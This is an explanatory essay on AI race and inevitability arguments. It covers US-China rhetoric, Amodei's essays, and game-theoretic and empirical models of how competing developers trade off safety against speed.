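# Arms race dynamics and inevitability arguments in AI development

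## What the race claim and the inevitability claim say

Two arguments recur in disputes over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI) and how tightly governments should regulate it. The race claim is that rivals are competing to build advanced AI first and that one's own side must win. The rivals are usually the United States and China, and sometimes the companies that make the most capable models. The inevitability claim is that somebody will build advanced AI whatever any person, company or government decides. "Advanced AI" here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The vocabulary comes from older arms races, such as the battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American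 fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

President Donald Trump made the race claim on September 13, 2026, when a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

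Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated the inevitability claim more fully in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that stopping the technology or even slowing it substantially was "fundamentally untenable", and that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor." He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on.

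### The premises of the race claim

The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" depends on four premises: that a rival is trying to build the same thing, that the race has a finish line, that the winner's prize lasts, and that the loser suffers a large loss, greater than any harm caused by hurrying. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. For example, people who study China's plans disagree about whether it is trying to reach AGI at all.

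An AI race has no obvious finish line. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 compares AI to the space race, but two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race had a clear endpoint in the Moon landing, while AI capabilities just keep accumulating. The best candidate for a finish line is recursive self-improvement. An AI good enough to improve itself might pull away from every competitor and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can permanently dominate every rival. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect chips, industrial capacity and electricity to be bottlenecks that cause diminishing returns, and they think a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began improving themselves. Someone who expects the returns to compound has no reason to accept that forecast.

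The prize may not last, because much of the knowledge involved leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach was effective, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Training frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, so the exception partly applies to AI too.

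In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what one side would do with a year's lead. It could sabotage the rival's program by hacking, bomb it, share the technology to appease the rival, or enjoy a year of fast growth until the rival built its own AGI. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that a military victory lasts only if the winner uses the lead to conquer or cripple the loser, or to threaten it with annihilation. The claim that the winner gains a lasting prize therefore depends on an assumption about what the winner is prepared to do, which advocates of racing seldom state.

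Opinions vary on how bad losing the race would be. Vice President JD Vance warned that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," while Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other major industry.

### Three forms of the inevitability claim

The strong form of the inevitability claim is that nothing can stop AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil come closest to holding it in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from reaching the valley floor. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for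 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

They also address the obvious counterexamples. They argue that the United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an edge, so one generation of restraint proves little. Where a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, as nuclear weapons did, they expect that efforts to prevent it will fail.

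The inventors' stories show only that when one inventor stays out, another soon turns up. Nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell, so their cases are little evidence of what happens when everyone able to build something agrees not to, or when governments forbid it. The nuclear example is more relevant, though many states that could have built the bomb never did. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago rejects "total technological determinism" and holds that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive.

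The conditional form, "if we do not build it, someone else will," is more modest. If five companies are building AI, each can truthfully say this because the other four would continue, but all five could stop together. Amodei anticipates this objection by applying the argument to countries instead of companies. The argument then depends on authoritarian governments continuing and on nobody being able to enforce an agreement on them. Both are claims about politics and inspection, which can change, and the invention of the transistor is irrelevant to them.

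The inevitability claim also has a weak form, in which stopping is possible but would cost too much. Amodei argues that even simple restraints fail because AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year." By September 2026, much wealth already depended on those expectations; AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) identifies optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. The prospect of a large financial loss is a serious argument against stopping, but people sometimes accept such losses, and governments can change their size. The commentator Dave Karpf (2026) raises this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that regulation changes what markets reward and that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable."

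### Holding one claim without the other

People often make both claims together, though the two are in some tension. If the outcome were fixed in every respect, there would be no point in urging anyone to win. Someone who holds both claims must mean that AI is coming regardless, but that who builds it, or when, is still open.

Amodei's January essay proposes that democracies deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, slow them down for a few years, and use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. But if export controls (government limits on selling such goods abroad) can delay a large country by several years, then decisions do affect the pace of AI. The inevitability claim is reduced to a judgment that rivals will not restrain themselves. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was asking the industry itself to slow the rate at which it improves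 its models. Barnett and colleagues have the same difficulty, to a lesser degree. Their essay closes by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the date can be changed.

One can also hold the race claim without the inevitability claim. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, wants the United States to win the AI race. Superville and Tang report that when Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace, Sacks replied that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He meant this as a challenge, but it still assumes that developers could choose not to build superintelligence.

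### Which race

At least three contests are called an AI race. In an arms race, states compete for military power. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers and investors' money. In a contest of diffusion, countries compete to spread AI through their own economies or to get the rest of the world using their products. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted that AI would be more like the combustion engine than a battleship, and so would produce many overlapping arms races rather than a single military one.

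*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications and found that "arms race" and "cold war", unlike "race" and "competition", frame AI as a question of national security and the other state as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures.

People who agree that there is a race can also want opposite policies. If winning means reaching AGI first, selling advanced chips to China helps a rival. Sacks, however, defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and by that definition refusing to sell sends customers to Chinese suppliers. Transformer attributes the Biden administration's chip restrictions partly to fear of a race to AGI, and the Trump administration's friendlier view of chip sales partly to the diffusion idea. The commercial race is a separate matter, because a Chinese threat might be a reason for some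 American company to be ahead, but not for Anthropic in particular to beat OpenAI. A commercial lead also may not last. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading companies change places on performance rankings month by month and that many users switch models for cost or convenience.

### When racing pays

Game theory gives a more exact description of the incentives in a race. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice. In a simple model, two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing. Racing means developing at full speed, or giving up safety to finish sooner. Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell and B's second.

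**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. If B paces, A gets 3 from pacing and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from pacing and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. A promise to pace would not hold on its own, since each side gains by breaking it. Inspections and penalties could help, because they change the payoffs.

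In a version of the game with only one payoff changed, racing against a rival that paces is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because haste causes accidents or the lead would not last.

**Stag hunt**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A now does best by pacing too. If B races, A still does best by racing. There are two equilibria, both pacing and both racing, and everything depends on what each expects of the other. (The hunters in the name can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for a hare.)

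Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. Pacing is then worth 3*p* to A on average. In the stag hunt, racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so pacing is better whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is always 1 more than pacing, so racing is better however much A trusts B to pace.

The premises of the race claim amount to claims about these quantities. A lasting prize raises the payoff from racing alone. If the rival is trying to win, *p* is low. If losing does great harm, the payoff from pacing alone is lower. When that payoff in the stag hunt is −3 instead of 0, A needs to be more than 80 percent confident that B will pace before pacing makes sense.

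Both sides racing is an equilibrium in both tables, so seeing two developers race does not show which game they are in. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, illustrates this with chess champions who mistakenly play furious games of chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Grace also describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside. If soldiers are likely enough, the payoff from both racing might fall from 1 to −1 in the stag hunt, and then pacing is the better choice whatever B does. The comparison with Troy is limited because soldiers in another city's horse stay in that city, while an uncontrolled AI might spread, so a developer that holds back alone is still exposed to its rival's accident. Researchers have built fuller models in which developers choose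 how much safety to give up, and those results also depend on the payoffs.

### How a race claim can make itself true

Suppose both sides in the stag hunt are pacing, and A's leaders tell their own legislators and investors that they are in a race they must win. B hears this too. B's estimate of the probability that A will pace falls below one half, so B starts to race. A sees this and races too. The claim was false when A's leaders made it, but it is now true, even though no payoff has changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same speech would have had no effect because both sides would already have been racing.

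Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to raise concerns about race rhetoric. They considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for other ways of describing AI development that might encourage collaboration. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced national ambitions.

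Grace Werner (2024) describes the sequence for the American case in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. AI companies call the contest winner-take-all to influence Washington, and Beijing is listening. If Chinese leaders come to believe that whoever falls behind will remain subordinate permanently, they could sensibly either hurry to catch up or act preemptively to stop the United States from winning the race, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips or seizing Taiwan. Either response would look to Americans like proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself look like threats to another, whose response leaves both less secure.

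The evidence that this has happened is thin. Transformer reports an anecdote from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and a Chinese participant remarked that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This single secondhand remark shows that the plan's language reached China, but not that it led any Chinese laboratory to speed up. Werner also cites China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund it announced in May 2024. Both came after American restrictions on chip sales, which would have given Beijing a reason to act even without any talk of a race in Washington.

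## Models of rivals who cut safety to finish first

In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, wrote a pair of equations for an arms race in which each side reacts to the other's weapons. Let *x* and *y* stand for the amount of armament that two countries hold. When the countries behave alike, the equations are:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

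The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country's armament grows. The term *ky* is its reaction to the rival's weapons, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts to a given number of them. The term −*ax* is how much the cost of the arms it already has slows that growth. The constant *g* stands for grievance or ambition, which would push the country to arm even if the rival had no weapons.

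The build-up stops when the drag balances the two pushes. If *x* equals *y*, each arsenal settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*), provided *a* is larger than *k*. Otherwise both arsenals grow without limit. Suppose *g* is 10 and *a* is 0.5. If *k* is 0.3, each arsenal settles at 10/0.2, or 50. If *k* is 0.45, each settles at 10/0.05, or 200, so a 50% stronger reaction makes the arsenals four times as large.

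Alarm about a rival raises *k*, and alarm in one country is enough to enlarge both arsenals. If *k* rises to 0.45 in the first country and stays at 0.3 in the second, the arsenals settle at about 83 and 70 instead of 50 each. A deeper grievance has a more limited effect, since doubling *g* only doubles the arsenals, while a large enough *k* makes them grow without limit.

The countries in Richardson's model react by fixed habit, and their race has no finish line. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes such quantitative races, in which states accumulate weapons of a known kind, from races for a new technology. In a technology race, the prize may be very large, and hasty development can itself cause a disaster that harms everyone.

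### Teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

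A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only with a safety level below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − *D* to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), since the leader's AI works with probability *s* and a working rival AI is worth 1 − *e*. The laggard does better by overtaking when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The most safety the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake is therefore min(1, *D*/*e*), the same formula that Armstrong and colleagues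 give.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.2, so its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. With enmity of 0.5, it keeps a safety level of 0.4. It can be completely safe and keep its lead only when enmity is 0.2 or less.

People who make the race claim usually say that the rival's victory would be terrible and that the rival is close behind. In this model, the first claim means that *e* is high and the second that *D* is small, and both reduce the level of safety a leader can maintain in the race. Both claims may be true, but a leader who believes them when they are false gives up safety needlessly. A government that can lower *e*, for instance through joint projects or shared technology, makes the race safer without ordering anyone to slow down.

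### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, teams do not know any team's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, each knows every team's. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2, meaning that the range of capabilities is twice as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

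| | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Private information** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Public information** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The reason is easiest to see in the no-information case, where each of *n* teams has the same 1/*n* chance of winning. A team bears the risk of its own carelessness only when it wins, which happens less often when there are more teams, while the gain from edging ahead stays the same. The safety level is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so it falls as *n* rises.

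Knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger because a strong team can then see when it has a close competitor. A strong team that knows only its own capability assumes it is ahead and stays careful. Weak teams take risks with safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, two very capable teams that see they are evenly matched will both abandon precautions.

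Both findings have exceptions. When enmity and *µ* are low, public information can be safer than private. When capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk under private information, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut safety. With enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

In all three conditions, the risks the teams take do not change the order of finish, and the most capable team wins just as it would have if every team had been completely safe.

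In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the no-information case, because groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. Developers now know much more about their own progress, but their knowledge of rivals is less complete. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. None of the three conditions allows for a team that is confident but mistaken. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so raise the risk.

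### When a small lead does not decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that certainty with odds. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ (capability minus safety, and unrelated to Richardson's *k*), the first wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *e* is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, their public-information result turns into the formula of Armstrong and colleagues.

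Lower decisiveness generally makes the race safer, because cutting safety gives a smaller advantage. It also changes how information affects risk. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners on safety. The second effect is larger only when small leads matter a lot. In the plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once *m* passes 6. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information. The 2013 paper's warning about openness therefore applies to races in which a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. An AI that could rapidly improve itself might create such a race.

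The researchers illustrate the model with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when the United States was not far behind, and the Americans hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. These cases, which the researchers picked, illustrate the model but do not test it. South Africa's neighbors, for example, could hardly have raced it to a bomb even if they had known about the program.

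Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state's caution protects it less, because the other may cause a disaster anyway. In the extreme case, where both states affect the risk equally and enmity is 1, the safety level that states choose without information falls by half.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits to deploy until it has caught up. But when hostility is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, the reverse of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

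### More companies, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the industry's total resources are fixed and more companies share them, each company puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also find that, above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 10. Otherwise, the winner gains 10 and the others gain nothing. A company sure to win can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it regardless, a company that stays out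 can expect −6. Any chance of winning is better than that, as long as joining the race adds little to the danger. As Dziuda said in UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026), companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This is a more careful version of "if we do not build it, someone else will." It explains how an executive can sincerely fear AI, build it anyway, and ask for rules that bind everyone. It does not show that any particular executive is sincere, because an executive who wanted only the prize would also keep building.

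*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a starker version for rival powers. If a catastrophe would destroy both of them whoever caused it, the risk does not affect either power's choice between going first and going second, and only the fear of losing does. But this holds only if the risk is equally large whoever goes first. A developer that could make the technology safer by taking longer would still benefit from taking care. The paper also assumes that the first to reach AGI gains lasting dominance and the other loses its sovereignty, which is the premise of the race claim that most needs evidence.

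Having fewer companies with less money would not always reduce the risk. Giving each company more resources lowers the risk when the market is below the critical size, because companies spend part of the money on safety, but raises it when the market is larger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too.

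Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response. Each company picks a fixed share of its computing power for research, and when one cuts its share, the others cut theirs by less. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the example only shows how much competition could matter if that scenario were right.

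In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given research share stays the same. If each newcomer brings its own danger, companies may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since nobody could then get ahead. This is compatible with the 2013 model's finding that public information can increase danger, because teams in that model learn how far ahead a rival is but not how to catch up.

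Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of going first can cause premature releases, but that competition can also lead companies to hold back so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

### Racing in simulations and experiments

The models so far assume that developers calculate their best choice. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England, and colleagues instead assume that developers copy choices that have been earning well. In their game, introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and share a market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer moves faster but may be caught and earn nothing that round. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, an unsafe developer facing one safe rival takes 60 percent of the market instead of half. A one-in-six chance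 of being caught cancels that gain if safety costs nothing. The winner also receives a final prize, and when the finish is near, that prize outweighs the earnings from each round and unsafe developers tend to win. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the game to networks and finds less conflict between private and public interest when some developers are much better connected than others.

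Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online for money. They analyzed data from 338 participants, each playing a technology company matched with a rival. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money. A winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

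In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Even so, participants in the 90 percent group often chose Unsafe.

The data supported none of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of being behind was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two full versions of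 the analysis.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Tiokhin and Derex made this comparison in a 2019 laboratory game in which players gathered information before guessing an answer. Players with competitors gathered less information before guessing and were less accurate.

Researchers have also had AI models play the race game. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models follow more extreme strategies than people do, which makes them poor substitutes for human players in studies like these.

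### Rushed work in structural biology

The best field evidence that racing lowers quality comes from biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these scores to study 20,434 structures. Hill and Stein predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure, using facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They treated this prediction as a measure of the project's potential, on the theory that promising projects attract more competitors.

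They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, up from about 6 percent. Scientists finished these projects more than two months sooner, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size and complexity in case promising proteins were harder to solve, but this made little difference. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. Quality fell less steeply with potential in federally funded groups whose mission was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first, as expected if competition is responsible. In a survey experiment covering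 several sciences, researchers who read that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

The prize for publishing a protein structure first is fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that came second were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. If scientists cut corners for that, companies competing for a much larger prize probably feel the pressure too. But a poor protein structure can be fixed, and later teams recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost that Hill and Stein put at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI developer who fears a catastrophe also has a stronger reason to be careful than a scientist who does not expect an error to kill anyone.

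### What the models leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that any increase in a team's safety reduces its capability by the same amount. In practice, some safety work makes a product better and easier to sell, so a developer can do that work without falling behind. In the model, teams also get their capabilities by chance, cannot inspect one another or sign agreements, and are not constrained by governments, customers or courts.

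The most important omission is time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that developers in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues decide once and for all. A developer that chooses only once cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down, or threaten to speed up again if the rival cheats. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the dangerous outcome gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others. But their model represents only the end of that process, so no team can see where it is heading and stop. Developers sometimes do stop in models where they respond to each other over time.

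## Models of rivals who have reason to slow down

In September 2026, the month Amodei called for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh asked whether companies that care only about profit would ever pace themselves voluntarily. Two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time may both hold back without a contract or a regulator, if each expects that speeding up would make the other speed up immediately. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this happens.

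### A safety line that moves

In their model, each of two companies chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a company that races for two years gains two units. The frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead. A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither company can change *g*.

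No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate *λ* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. In the simplest case *λ* is constant, but in the general version it can grow with the distance above the threshold. The danger comes from capability that already exists, so companies that pause above the threshold remain in danger until safety catches up.

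Before any disaster, the first company earns profits at the rate exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂), where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two companies' capabilities. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, one more unit of its own capability raises its profits by 35 percent, and one more unit of its rival's lowers them by 18 percent. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

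Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behavior. In the racing profile, both companies develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, tied companies race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed *g*. If they start somewhat above the line, they pause until safety reaches them. A company that has fallen behind races to catch up, while a leader that is not too far above the line stops and waits for its rival, sometimes after racing a little further.

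### Three ranges of risk

Suppose both companies start level on the safety line. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) and they run no risk. The value of all their future profits, as a multiple of current profits, is

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If they race, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but a constant hazard reduces the value of the future just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is then worth

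1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

With *r* = 0.15, *α* − *β* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 10. Racing is worth about 14.3 when *λ* is 0.02 and 6.7 when *λ* is 0.10.

A hazard of 0.02 is low enough for the companies to keep racing, but if time is measured in years, it gives them an even chance of causing a disaster within 35 years. They race because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

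When *λ* is 0.10, both companies would rather pace together than race together. That preference alone doesn't make them pace, since players in the prisoner's dilemma share it and still race. But here each company can respond to the other, so one that breaks away gets only a small lead before its rival starts racing too. Pacing can therefore be an equilibrium whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing, though racing may be an equilibrium as well.

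The cutoffs follow from what a company loses by slowing from full speed to the speed of safety. If it slows alone, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it loses only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival then reduces its profits less quickly. Slowing down is worthwhile when the hazard avoided exceeds the loss. This produces three ranges, shown here with *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5.

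| Constant hazard | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance from the line, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

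At *λ* = 0.10 the example is in the middle range, where the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. Changing *α* to 0.15 and *β* to 0.05 leaves the joint payoffs at 10 and 6.7 but lowers the upper cutoff to 0.075, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. So a race that both companies would like to escape is more likely to persist when each company's progress does more damage to the other.

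The incentive that keeps such a race going can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company on the safety line has a slight lead over a rival that will race no matter what. The leader races too, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 to it, 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing until the rival catches up.

Starting late can also rule out pacing. With *λ* at 0.10 in the example above, tied companies that have overshot the line will pause for up to about 3.2 years while safety catches up. If the wait would be longer, they give up on safety and race. Where both equilibria exist and *α* is greater than *r* + *λ*, companies can earn even more than by pacing if they take turns running ahead of safety, which brings back some of the danger.

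The race in this model has no finish line, and a lead brings higher profits but never a decisive strategic advantage. Safety improves at the same speed no matter how little the companies spend on it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a government that expected to be permanently dominated if it lost would have a stronger reason to race than these profit functions allow.

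### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* before a rival sees new capability and that capability begins to affect profits and risk. A company that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the rival finds out, it can match the cheater's speed but can no longer catch up.

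In the middle range, pacing therefore holds only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers in the table, the longest lag that allows pacing is about one year when the hazard is 0.06 and 5.8 years when it is 0.10. Below the lower cutoff no lag is short enough, and above the upper cutoff companies can sustain pacing at any lag. Openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

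This effect and the earlier finding that public information can make a race more dangerous seem to conflict, but both could operate at once in a real race. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers act only once, so they learn from the information only how close the contest is. When developers act repeatedly, they also learn whether a rival has stopped pacing.

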